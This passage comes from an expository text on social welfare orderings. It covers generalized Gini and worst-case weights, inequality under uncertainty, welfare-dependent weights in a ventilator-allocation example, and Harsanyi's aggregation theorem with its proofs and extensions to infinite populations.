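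The sum, the minimum and their mixtures belong to the family. The sum has equal weights, the minimum has (1, 0, 0), and the mixture at ρ = 1/2 has (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The Gini weights also include the average of the two lowest utilities. B's value is 2/9 of the minimum (3), plus 4/9 of the average of the two lowest utilities (4.5), plus 3/9 of the overall average (7), which comes to 5. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes the general version of this breakdown, in which any list of falling weights gives an average of points on the generalised Lorenz curve, which plots the total utility of the worst-off person, then of the two worst-off, and so on.

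According to the same work, minimising the Gini index alone can lead to outcomes that are not Pareto optimal. The index is 0 for (5, 5, 5) and positive for (6, 7, 8), although everyone is better off in the second profile. The weighted sum avoids this problem because it also counts the average.

### Inequality before and after the draw

Weights for positions raise a difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) addresses it with sets of weights. The example below comes from that paper, as presented in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004). Two people face two equally likely states of the world, and a government chooses among three policies. The last three columns apply the Gini weights for two people, 3/4 and 1/4.

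| Policy | First state | Second state | Ex post value | Ex ante value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair draw | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The ex post value applies the weights in each state and then takes the expected value. It is the same for the fair draw and the fixed winner, because one person ends up with everything in both. The ex ante value applies the weights to each person's expected income, so it is the same for shared luck and the fair draw. The average of the two values is different for each of the three policies.

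Weights for positions can't do this if we apply them directly to the four numbers in each policy. Every policy contains two zeros and two ones, so the sorted lists are identical. Worst-case weighting can, because it can attach weights to particular combinations of person and state. The ex post value is the lowest weighted sum over one set of such weights, and the ex ante value is the lowest over another. If we form a new set by averaging each list of weights in the first set with each list in the second, the lowest weighted sum over the new set is the average of the two values. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore propose worst-case weighting, which they call "min-of-means", as the family large enough to include this average.

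Gajdos and Maurin doubt that the evaluation has to take this form. They show that a few axioms, including continuity and respect for agreement between the two points of view, imply that the value lies strictly between the ex ante and ex post values whenever these differ. But where it lies between them may vary from case to case, and they see no clear reason to require a worst case.

Their example concerns international trade. Without trade, workers in two sectors each earn $1,000 a month. With trade, those in the second sector earn $1,500 in good times and $600 in bad times. If both are equally likely, the Gini weights give trade an ex ante value of $1,012.50 and an ex post value of $912.50, against $1,000 without trade. Whether trade is an improvement depends on how much importance society gives to the ex ante and ex post values.

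### Weights that depend on the welfare they produce

A single ρ applies equally in good times and bad. Echenique and colleagues let the set of weights depend on how well off society is, as measured by the value that the weights themselves produce. Each welfare level v has its own set Π(v), and the value of a profile is a v that satisfies

min {π·x : π is in Π(v)} = v.

Such a v is called a fixed point, because using it to choose the weights gives the same v again. If more than one v qualifies, the value is the smallest of them.

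Their ventilator example starts from the average-minimum mixture, with ρ equal to v. Suppose some patients are vulnerable and have a 10% chance of survival without a ventilator, while the rest have a 50% chance. A ventilator doubles either chance. There are enough ventilators for half of the patients, and each patient's utility is their chance of survival. If 10% of patients are vulnerable and they get ventilators first, the average chance is 0.67 and the lowest is 0.2. The value must satisfy v = 0.67(1 − v) + 0.2v, so v is about 0.456. This solution is unique because the right-hand side falls as v rises.

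| Vulnerable patients | Who goes first | Average | Minimum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The vulnerable | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.456 |
| 10% | The others | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.441 |
| 20% | The vulnerable | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.424 |
| 20% | The others | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.427 |

The best policy changes when 18.75% of patients are vulnerable. With ventilators for only 30% of patients, it changes at 16.25%, because scarcity lowers welfare, which reduces the priority of the worst-off. If there aren't enough ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, some of them stay at 10% under either policy. Putting the non-vulnerable patients first then raises the average without lowering the minimum. Echenique and colleagues call this the crisis region.

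In this example, a mixture with ρ fixed at 3/7 also changes policy at 18.75% when half the patients can have ventilators, and also favours the others throughout the crisis region. Only the shift from 18.75% to 16.25% requires weights that respond to welfare. So when hospitals switch to saving the most patients in an emergency, their priorities may not have changed. Echenique and colleagues cite Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff evacuated patients who could walk before the critically ill after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. That decision fits their model, but it would also fit a model with fixed weights on the average and the minimum.

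In the ventilator model, Π(v) grows as welfare rises, which Echenique and colleagues call a monotone increasing fan. Society is closer to utilitarian when welfare is low and closer to maximin when it is high. They prove that an ordering of non-negative profiles has this form, with sets that change continuously, exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

- Monotonicity: raising some utilities and lowering none never makes a profile worse, and raising all of them makes it better.
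- Continuity.
- Convexity: if two profiles are each better than some equal profile, so is any mixture of them.
- Mixing invariance: if a profile is as good as an equal profile, so is any mixture of the two.
- Increasing inequality aversion: if a profile is better than an equal one, it remains better when we shrink both in the same proportion.

The last axiom implies that if (4, 10) is better than (6, 6), then (2, 5) is better than (3, 3). The converse need not hold, so society may accept an inequality when utilities are low and reject it when they are twice as high. Mixing invariance keeps the weighted sums linear. Ranking by the product of utilities violates it, because (2, 8) and (4, 4) have the same product but the profile halfway between them, (3, 6), has a higher one.

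The proof recovers the weights from the ordering. For each level c, let Π(c) be the set of weight lists that give every profile better than (c, ..., c) a weighted sum of at least c. By convexity, the better profiles form a convex set, so a flat boundary separates them from (c, ..., c), and Π(c) is not empty. Suppose an unequal profile x is exactly as good as (c, ..., c). By mixing invariance, no profile on the line between the two is better than either, so a flat boundary can separate the whole line from the better profiles. The weights for this boundary give x a sum of exactly c, and no list in Π(c) gives x a smaller sum. Increasing inequality aversion ensures that the sets Π(c) grow with c.

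Reversing the last axiom gives decreasing inequality aversion, under which a profile that is better than an equal one remains better when we scale both up by the same factor. The sets then shrink as welfare rises, in a monotone decreasing fan. For example, one might prefer two people to have $50,000 each rather than $95,000 and $25,000, to keep both away from poverty, yet prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. Echenique and colleagues also mention a 2021 American law that barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere.

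An extreme decreasing fan uses the minimum up to some threshold and the average above it. With a threshold of 4, the value of the profile (4.01, 20) is about 12, while the value of (4, 20) is 4. For the second profile, both 4 and 12 are fixed points, and the rule takes the smaller. Because a tiny loss can cause a large drop in value, decreasing fans need a weaker continuity axiom. The theorem for them also assumes that a profile in which anyone has zero is as bad as one in which everyone has zero.

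Both kinds of fan generally violate full comparability, because doubling everyone's utility can change which weights apply. The violation is reasonable when utilities are chances of survival, which have a natural zero and unit. If the units are arbitrary, it makes little sense for the weights to depend on whether welfare is above or below 4.

### Utilities relative to each person's maximum

Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, divides each person's utility by the highest level that person could reach in the situation, which he interprets as the person's ability. He then scores each feasible profile by the lowest weighted sum of these rescaled utilities over a symmetric set of weights, and chooses the profiles with the highest score. The rule is "relative utilitarianism" if the set contains only equal weights, and "relative maximin" if it contains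 all weights in the simplex. Relative maximin closely resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, in which everyone gets the same fraction of their maximum.

Suppose Ann and Bob divide a fixed amount of capital. Ann could produce 10 units of goods with all of it and Bob could produce 5, and each person's output is proportional to their capital. If we count goods as utility, ordinary maximin gives Bob two thirds of the capital, so that both produce 3.33. Relative maximin gives each of them half, so that Ann produces 5 and Bob 2.5. Relative utilitarianism is indifferent between all divisions, because the fractions of their maximum outputs that Ann and Bob produce always sum to 1.

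The person with the larger weight may be better off in absolute terms. If Ann produces 4 and Bob 2.5, Ann has more, but relative maximin puts all the weight on her because she has only 40% of her maximum while Bob has 50% of his. Nakamura defends this for cases in which people had equal opportunities and differ little in talent, so that ability reflects effort. In other cases, relative maximin can be harsh. In Sen's example, a disabled person and a pleasure-wizard share $100,000, and their maximum utilities are 10 and 20 respectively. Dividing each person's utility by their maximum makes the two look identical, so relative maximin gives them equal incomes, however little utility the disabled person gets from the money.

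### Whether this is still weighted utilitarianism

Echenique and colleagues describe the utilitarian and maximin orderings as special cases of weighted utilitarianism, with welfare weights that sum to one. For maximin, this is true only if the weights may vary with the profile. Sakamoto (2021) also uses the term broadly in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, where he shows that only "weighted utilitarianisms with variable weights" satisfy the Pareto principle, continuity and full comparability. In this class, the weights must be the same for any two profiles that differ only by a common change of unit and zero.

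Without some such restriction, the name would cover any ordering that satisfies continuity and weak Pareto, because a profile's representative utility then lies between its lowest and highest entries, so some list of weights produces it. For example, ranking by the product of utilities gives B a representative utility of 6, and so do the weights (2/3, 0, 1/3). Sakamoto's restriction excludes the product because any weights that give B a value of 6 must give it 16 once everyone has 10 more, whereas the product then gives about 16.6. Even so, his class includes rules that give the best-off person the most weight. Worst-case weighting is narrower because it fixes the set of lists in advance and always uses the lowest weighted sum.

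The term "weighted utilitarianism" accurately describes the formula for maximin but not the moral view behind it, because worst-case weighting gives up a central feature of utilitarianism. Under fixed weights, two equally good profiles remain equally good when the same person gains the same amount in both. Under maximin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, but if person 2 gains one unit in each, they become (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the first is better. How much a person's gain counts therefore depends on how well off everyone else is, which utilitarians deny.

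Harsanyi's theorem yields a single list of weights for all profiles, so it does not support maximin, which changes the list whenever a different person becomes the worst off.

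## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that society must rank profiles by a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities if society and its members all rank lotteries by expected utility and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. These conditions rule out all other rankings, including ranking by the minimum utility.

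The theorem concerns a fixed group of people, a society, and a set of lotteries over social outcomes. Its premises are:

1. Each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
2. Society's ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies these axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference).

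Take any vNM utility function Uᵢ for each person i and any vNM utility function W for society, and let Uᵢ(p) and W(p) be the expected utilities of a lottery p. Then there are numbers a₁, ..., aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + ... + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant b adds the same amount to every lottery's value, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The numbers a₁, ..., aₙ are weights, but the three premises don't guarantee that they are non-negative or that they sum to one.

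"Society" can be a government or a single person. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Harsanyi had in mind anyone who takes a moral point of view and forms moral preferences, which may differ from their private ones.

### What each premise rules out

The first premise rules out people who value certainty for its own sake. For example, it excludes anyone who prefers a sure $200 to a gamble but prefers the gamble when a coin toss decides whether they get their choice or only $100.

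The second premise requires society to rank every pair of lotteries, and it also rules out a preference for fair procedures. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. If we mix each option half and half with giving it to Bob, the first becomes a coin toss and the second is unchanged. By independence, the coin toss is then only as good as giving Bob the kidney. Many people would think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. A society that ranked lotteries by the lowest individual expected utility would also prefer the coin toss, so the premise excludes that form of maximin too.

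Pareto indifference rules out any concern for how people's fortunes are combined. In the earlier example, shared luck and the fair draw each give two people an even chance of winning. Shared luck always leads to equality and the fair draw never does. But if each person cares only about their own result, both are indifferent between the two, so society must be too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi meant the condition to exclude impersonal cultural values and the interests of a state apart from its citizens. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) suggests that the condition may be acceptable only when people's preferences concern their own welfare.

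Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone ranks the same lotteries, and so accepts the same probabilities. This is reasonable for roulette but not for a horse race, where people form their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, show that the theorem's premises generally contradict each other when these probabilities differ.

### Ann and Bob

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the weighted sum for two people, Ann and Bob, who are about to receive some fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. Suppose that an apple has utility 0.5 for Ann, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, and that a strawberry has utility 0.75 for Bob, meaning he is indifferent between a strawberry and a 75% chance of a banana with a 25% chance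 of a coconut.

Society's scale also runs from 0 to 1, with coconuts for both at 0 and bananas for both at 1. Let a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob have social utility 0.6, and the reverse 0.4. These two numbers will turn out to be the weights. We want to find x, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

We start by giving fruit to one person at a time:

- **Only Ann gets her fruit.** If Bob gets a coconut in any case, Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, and Bob is unaffected. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent as well. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore have social utility 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.
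- **Only Bob gets his fruit.** In the same way, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob have social utility 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3.

Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both | 0.5x |
| Exactly one | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

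In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by Pareto indifference so is society. Hence 0.5x = 0.3, so x = 0.6, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75.

The same steps work for any numbers. If Ann's utility from her fruit is a, Bob's from his is s, and the weights are w and v, then x = wa + vs. Pareto indifference lets us replace a lottery in which Ann and Bob get their fruit together with one in which they get it separately, and expected utility lets us add up the separate cases.

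The weights sum to one because of where we put the top of each scale. When both people get bananas, each has utility 1, so the weighted sum is w + v. We also gave this outcome social utility 1, so w + v = 1. If we instead gave Bob utility 1 for a strawberry, his weight would be the social utility of giving him a strawberry and Ann a coconut, which is 0.3, and the weights would sum to 0.9. The ranking of lotteries would stay the same. If we doubled the original social utilities and added 5, the weights would become 1.2 and 0.8, and the constant b would be 5.

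### The general proof

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, give a short proof for any number of people and any set of options that can be mixed in given proportions, even if the lotteries have no underlying list of certain outcomes. For each lottery p, let U(p) be the profile of everyone's expected utilities, (U₁(p), ..., Uₙ(p)), and let K be the set of all such profiles.

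1. **Social utility depends only on the profile.** If two lotteries give the same profile, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. There is therefore a function F on K such that W(p) = F(U(p)) for every lottery p.
2. **K is convex.** If p gives the profile x and q gives y, tossing a fair coin to choose between p and q gives the profile halfway between x and y. Other mixtures give the other profiles on the line from x to y.
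3. **F preserves mixtures.** Society's expected utility from the coin toss is the average of W(p) and W(q). By step 1, this means that the value of F halfway between x and y is the average of F(x) and F(y). The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion.
4. **F is a weighted sum plus a constant.** Choose a profile z inside K, away from its edges, and consider changes from z. Because F preserves mixtures, halving a change halves its effect on F, so we can assign a value to a change too large to fit inside K by shrinking it and multiplying back. The midpoint of two changes has the average of their values, so the two changes together have the sum of their values. We can then split any change into one part for each person. If raising person i's utility by one unit is worth aᵢ, a change that raises it by tᵢ for each person i is worth a₁t₁ + ... + aₙtₙ.

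In step 4, K may be too thin to contain a change that affects only one person. With two people, for example, K may be a line segment. We can then extend F linearly beyond the segment in many ways, because its graph over the segment is a straight line and many planes pass through that line. Each plane gives a correct formula for W with different weights.

Hänni gives another proof for a finite number of outcomes, inspired by one of Hammond's. Each utility function can be written as a list with one number per outcome. If society's list isn't a weighted sum of the individual lists plus a constant, subtracting the closest such sum leaves a remainder. Shifting probability towards outcomes with a positive remainder and away from those with a negative one, in proportion to the remainder, leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged but raises society's. This violates Pareto indifference.

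Suppose, for instance, that society thinks a second banana adds less than the first:

| | Coconuts for both | Banana for Ann only | Banana for Bob only | Bananas for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Social utility | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.075 |

If each outcome has a probability of 25%, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a banana, and society's expected utility is 0.425. If the probability of each middle outcome rises to 35% and that of each of the other two falls to 15%, Ann and Bob still have even chances, but society's expected utility rises to 0.455. With the other social utilities fixed, this conflict is avoided only if the outcome in which both get a banana has a social utility of 1.

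### Whether the proof is a trick

In *Harsanyi's trick*, Schwarz (2022) traces the whole result to the equation in step 3, where the value of an average profile equals the average of the profiles' values. This rules out a declining marginal value of people's utilities, and it also prevents the value of Ann's utility from depending on Bob's utility. Suppose society valued every profile by the product of the two utilities. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have an expected value of 0, since both products are 0, but its expected profile, (0.5, 0.5), would have a value of 0.25. The premises require these two values to be equal.

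Schwarz calls the theorem a trick because each premise looks harmless until we combine it with the others. In Schwarz's example, we care only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts, and measure both on scales from 0 to 1. We define the remoteness of a lottery between two holidays as their average remoteness, and do the same for duration. If we also rank lotteries by expected value, and like the farthest trip of no duration as much as the longest stay at home, then the value of every holiday is its remoteness plus its duration. This is absurd, because we could have measured remoteness by the logarithm of the distance instead, and the value of a holiday can't be a linear function of both measures of remoteness.

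The holiday argument fails because nobody has a reason to judge a lottery by its average remoteness. Someone might much prefer a guaranteed medium-length journey to a gamble between staying home and flying to the other side of the world. Harsanyi does have a reason to use averages, because Ann herself ranks lotteries by their expected utility. We can't replace her vNM utilities with their logarithms, since the expected values would no longer match her preferences.

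Schwarz is right, though, that the premises are much more demanding together than they look separately. The theorem depends on applying Pareto indifference to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain. If it applied only to the latter, society could value each outcome by the product of people's utilities, rank lotteries by the expected product, and satisfy every premise.

### The signs of the weights

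Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Hänni's example is a society whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities. This society is indifferent whenever all its members are, and it ranks lotteries by expected utility, but it ranks giving everyone coconuts above giving everyone bananas when all its members prefer bananas.

Negative weights don't have to come from hostility. Suppose a town has three options, with these utilities for Ann and Bob:

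| Option | Ann | Bob | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Road | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Park | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The town likes the park best, perhaps because it treats Ann and Bob alike. No two lotteries over these options give the same profile of expected utilities, so the town can't violate Pareto indifference. The only weights that fit the table are −1.9 for Ann and −2.1 for Bob, with a constant of 2.5. These weights are negative because Ann and Bob both prefer a coin toss between the library and the road, which gives them 0.5 each, to the park, while the town values the coin toss at 0.5 and the park at 0.9.

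If the town could also do nothing, with a utility of 0 for both people, Pareto indifference would restrict its ranking. A lottery with a 40% chance of the library, a 40% chance of the road and a 20% chance of nothing gives Ann and Bob 0.4 each, the same as the park, so the lottery and the park must have the same social utility. If doing nothing has social utility 0, that social utility is 0.4. To keep the park at 0.9, the town would have to value doing nothing at 2.5, far above every other option.

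Stronger Pareto conditions rule out negative weights. Pivato sets out two of them in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Semistrong Pareto requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, and it gives non-negative weights. Strong Pareto, together with Pareto indifference, gives positive weights. The reason is easiest to see when Ann prefers some lottery p to another, q, and everyone else is indifferent between them. W(p) − W(q) then equals Ann's weight times her gain from p. This difference can't be negative under semistrong Pareto and must be positive under strong Pareto.

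Weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one lottery to another, implies semistrong Pareto if some outcome is better for everyone than another. Suppose everyone finds s at least as good as r, but society prefers r. Everyone strictly prefers s mixed with a tiny chance of bananas for both to r mixed with the same chance of coconuts for both, so by weak Pareto society must too. But if the chance is small enough, society still prefers the mixture containing r, which is a contradiction. Weak Pareto therefore also gives non-negative weights. At least one must be positive, since society has to prefer bananas for both to coconuts for both. The others can be zero, so weak Pareto permits a dictator. Weymark (1995), in *Further remarks on Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*, proves weak Pareto versions of the theorem in Coulhon and Mongin's general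 setting.

| Condition added to expected utility | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference only | Positive, zero or negative |
| Semistrong Pareto | Non-negative |
| Weak Pareto, if some lottery is better for everyone than some other | Non-negative, at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference | All positive |

If the weights are non-negative and at least one is positive, dividing them by their sum gives welfare weights in the simplex. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used only Pareto indifference in the 1955 theorem but already suggested a stronger condition in a footnote.

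### When the weights are unique

Different weights can describe the same social ranking, as when people have identical utility functions, a case Mongin and Pivato mention. If Ann and Bob always have the same utility, weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) give every lottery the same social utility. So do weights of (1.5, −0.5), even if society satisfies strong Pareto. The stronger Pareto conditions therefore guarantee only that we can choose weights with the signs in the table.

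The same thing happens when one person's utility is a weighted sum of other people's. Suppose Cara's utility is always the average of Ann's and Bob's. Weights of 0.3 for Ann, 0.3 for Bob and 0.4 for Cara then give the same ranking as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because a weight of 0.4 on Cara is equivalent to an extra 0.2 each on Ann and Bob.

The independent prospects condition excludes these cases. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries such that the person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. The person's weight is then the difference in social utility between the two lotteries divided by the difference in that person's utility. Once we fix everyone's utility function, only the scale of society's utility remains free. Doubling that scale doubles every weight, so normalising the weights to sum to one makes them unique.

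Conflicts of interest can violate independent prospects too. Suppose Ann and Bob both claim a piece of land, and the only possible outcomes are that one or the other gets all of it. Each has utility 1 with the land and 0 without it, so their expected utilities always sum to 1. Anything that changes Ann's chances also changes Bob's. Let society's utility be 0.6 if Ann gets the land and 0.4 if Bob does. All of the following formulas are correct:

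| Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Constant | Ann's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | −1 | 53% |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Not defined |

With non-negative weights, Ann's share can be anything above 50%, including 100%. Society's choices show that it favours Ann, but not whether it favours her slightly or gives the other person no weight. Strong Pareto doesn't narrow this range, because no lottery is better for one of them without being worse for the other.

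The weights can be unique only if there are also more outcomes than people. With ten outcomes, at most nine people can have independent utilities, so a country of a million people that chooses among lotteries over ten policies never has unique weights. To have them, it would need a much wider range of lotteries, including some that affect only one citizen.

### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's own proof assumed, without saying so, that such lotteries exist. The proof relies on a lemma about multiples. Suppose everyone's utility and society's are set to zero at the same outcome. If one lottery then has three times the utility of another on everyone's scale, it also has three times the social utility. Harsanyi combined this lemma with lotteries in which one person has positive utility and everyone else has zero. The example of Ann and Bob uses the same device when it gives one of them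 a coconut and the other something better. In the land dispute, the available outcomes can't be combined into such lotteries, because none of them gives both people zero utility.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with first pointing out the unstated assumption, in 1983. Coulhon and Mongin treat Resnik's argument as an alleged counterexample to the theorem and call Harsanyi's proof faulty. But the theorem is correct without the assumption. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 had already shown that Harsanyi didn't need it.

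Several simpler or more general proofs followed. Fishburn's proof in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) has the same high generality as Domotor's. Border's proof in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) uses a separating hyperplane, the same kind of flat boundary that gave supporting weights for the maximin choice. Coulhon and Mongin wanted a proof as general as Fishburn's but shorter. Hammond published another simple proof in 1992.

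Mandler (2005), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming*, reduced the theorem to an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The general idea is to find the change in probabilities that lowers social utility most without lowering anyone's expected utility. Semistrong Pareto implies that no such change lowers social utility, so the largest possible loss is zero. The duality theorem of linear programming gives a non-negative weight for each person. Mandler gets positive weights from a stronger Pareto condition by adjusting the problem slightly.

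Harsanyi stated the missing assumption in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend it by arguing that ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible, so we needn't be able to recombine people's outcomes freely in practice. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what form a moral ranking must take. If a government considers only the lotteries it could really face, the later proofs still give it a weighted sum, but the weights may not be unique.

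### Equal weights need another premise

The premises don't imply that the weights are equal. A society that gives Ann a weight of 0.99 and Bob a weight of 0.01 satisfies all of them, as well as strong Pareto. It would rather give Ann a banana and Bob a coconut than toss a coin between that and the reverse.

Anonymity would exclude this society, but Coulhon and Mongin point out that we can't state anonymity for a single set of utility functions. Anonymity compares how society ranks lotteries now with how it would rank them if Ann and Bob swapped utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem applies to each of these situations separately and doesn't require the weights to be the same in both. Coulhon and Mongin therefore reject Harsanyi's 1977 claim that the average form of Bentham's utilitarianism follows from the theorem.

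Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights could be unequal, and that different moral observers could choose different ones. He later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that the weights become equal. Rescaling can always do this when the weights are positive, but it doesn't change the ranking, so in the fruit example a banana for Ann would still count for one and a half times as much as a banana for Bob.

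## Zhou's theorem for societies of any size

Harsanyi's theorem gives each person a weight and adds up the weighted utilities, so it applies to a finite society. But economists often work with infinite ones. If humanity has no known last generation, they can model its future as an endless sequence of generations. A market with millions of consumers is often simpler to model as a continuum of people, one for each number from 0 to 1. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) mention in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that infinite societies can be useful even when the real one is small. A government that doesn't know what its citizens want can treat each citizen as an infinite set of possible types, each with its own preferences.

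The finite proof fails at its last step, which splits a change in utilities into one part for each person and adds up the parts. Suppose a policy gives every generation one more unit of utility. No finite number of gains to single generations adds up to this, so we can't work out the policy's value from the values of the single gains. Suitable weights may not even exist. If every generation has the same positive weight, the policy has infinite value. If every generation has a weight of zero, the weighted gains add up to zero, although society may still value the policy.

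### Linear aggregation without individual weights

Zhou (1997), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, solved this problem by replacing the list of weights with a linear rule. A rule L that assigns a number to each profile is linear if L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y) and L(cx) = cL(x) for any number c. In a finite society, every linear rule is a weighted sum, and a person's weight is the number L assigns to the profile in which they have 1 and everyone else has 0. A linear rule need not be a weighted sum when the society is infinite.

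Zhou's two main results share three assumptions:

- The society is any set of people, finite or infinite.
- The options are lotteries, or anything else that we can mix in given proportions.
- Each person's preferences and society's ranking all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so each has a vNM utility function with ordinary numbers as values.

As before, let U(p) be the profile of everyone's expected utilities from a lottery p, and let W(p) be society's expected utility. Then:

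- Pareto indifference holds if and only if W(p) = L(U(p)) + b for some linear rule L and constant b.
- Semistrong Pareto holds if and only if we can also choose L to be non-negative, meaning that L(x) ≥ 0 whenever nobody has a negative utility in x.

In the second result, L has to be non-negative only for changes in utility that lotteries can produce, and for multiples of these changes. As McCarthy and colleagues point out, L still adds up over groups. If we divide society into two parts, the value of a profile is the sum of the values of the two parts' utilities.

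### Why the proof works for any number of people

McCarthy and colleagues give a short proof of the first result that uses only basic linear algebra.

1. **Define L for changes in utility.** Replacing lottery q with lottery p changes everyone's utilities by U(p) − U(q). Let the value of this change be W(p) − W(q), and let the value of any multiple of it be the same multiple of W(p) − W(q).
2. **Check that L is well defined.** Different pairs of lotteries may produce the same change, or multiples of it. Suppose that replacing q with p raises everyone's utility by exactly twice as much as replacing s with r. Then a lottery with a 1/3 chance of p and a 2/3 chance of s gives everyone the same expected utility as one with a 1/3 chance of q and a 2/3 chance of r. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent between these two lotteries, so W(p) + 2W(s) = W(q) + 2W(r). Society's gain from replacing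 q with p is therefore exactly twice its gain from replacing s with r. The same argument works for any other ratio.
3. **Check that L is linear.** As in the finite proof, mixing two changes half and half averages their values, so the two changes together have the sum of their values.
4. **Extend L to all profiles.** Lotteries may not be able to produce every change. We can choose values for the missing ones freely, as long as L stays linear, because they never affect how society ranks lotteries. If infinitely many independent choices are needed, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, and L may have no explicit formula.

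None of these steps considers people one at a time. Steps 2 and 3 need only four lotteries each, however many people there are.

Semistrong Pareto makes L non-negative. If replacing q with p lowers nobody's utility, society finds p at least as good as q, so W(p) − W(q) can't be negative. This argument doesn't cover the values chosen in step 4. In a finite society, we can always choose them so that L stays non-negative, but in an infinite one this may be impossible.

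### A total mass of one

Zhou also proved that under some regularity conditions, the linear rule is an integral over the population. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey state this result for a continuum of people, numbered from 0 to 1, and lotteries over a finite set of policies. They assume that people's utilities vary continuously with their number, so that people with nearby numbers have similar preferences. They also assume that there are two lotteries such that everyone prefers the same one. We can set everyone's utility from the worse of these lotteries to zero, and society's too. Unless society is indifferent between all lotteries, it satisfies semistrong Pareto if and only if its utility function is

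u = κ ∫ uᵢ dλ(i),

where uᵢ is person i's utility function, κ is a positive number and λ is a probability measure on the population. The number κ only sets the scale of society's utility.

Here, "weights that sum to one" means a probability measure, which spreads a total mass of one over the population. Each group of people gets a share of the mass, and separate groups combined get the sum of their shares, even if there are infinitely many groups. Suppose each person's utility equals their number, so the person at 0.3 has a utility of 0.3.

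| How the mass is spread | Share of people numbered below 1/2 | Value of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| More towards 0, with density 2 − 2i | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| All on the person at 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, no single person has any weight, but every interval of people does. The third row is a dictatorship.

Both regularity conditions are needed to get from L to an integral. Continuity makes every profile a continuous function on the population. The unanimous preference then lets us extend L to all continuous functions while keeping it non-negative. Any such function lies below some multiple of the gain that everyone gets from the better lottery, and this limits how large the value of L at that function must be. We can then write L as an integral using a theorem of Frigyes Riesz.

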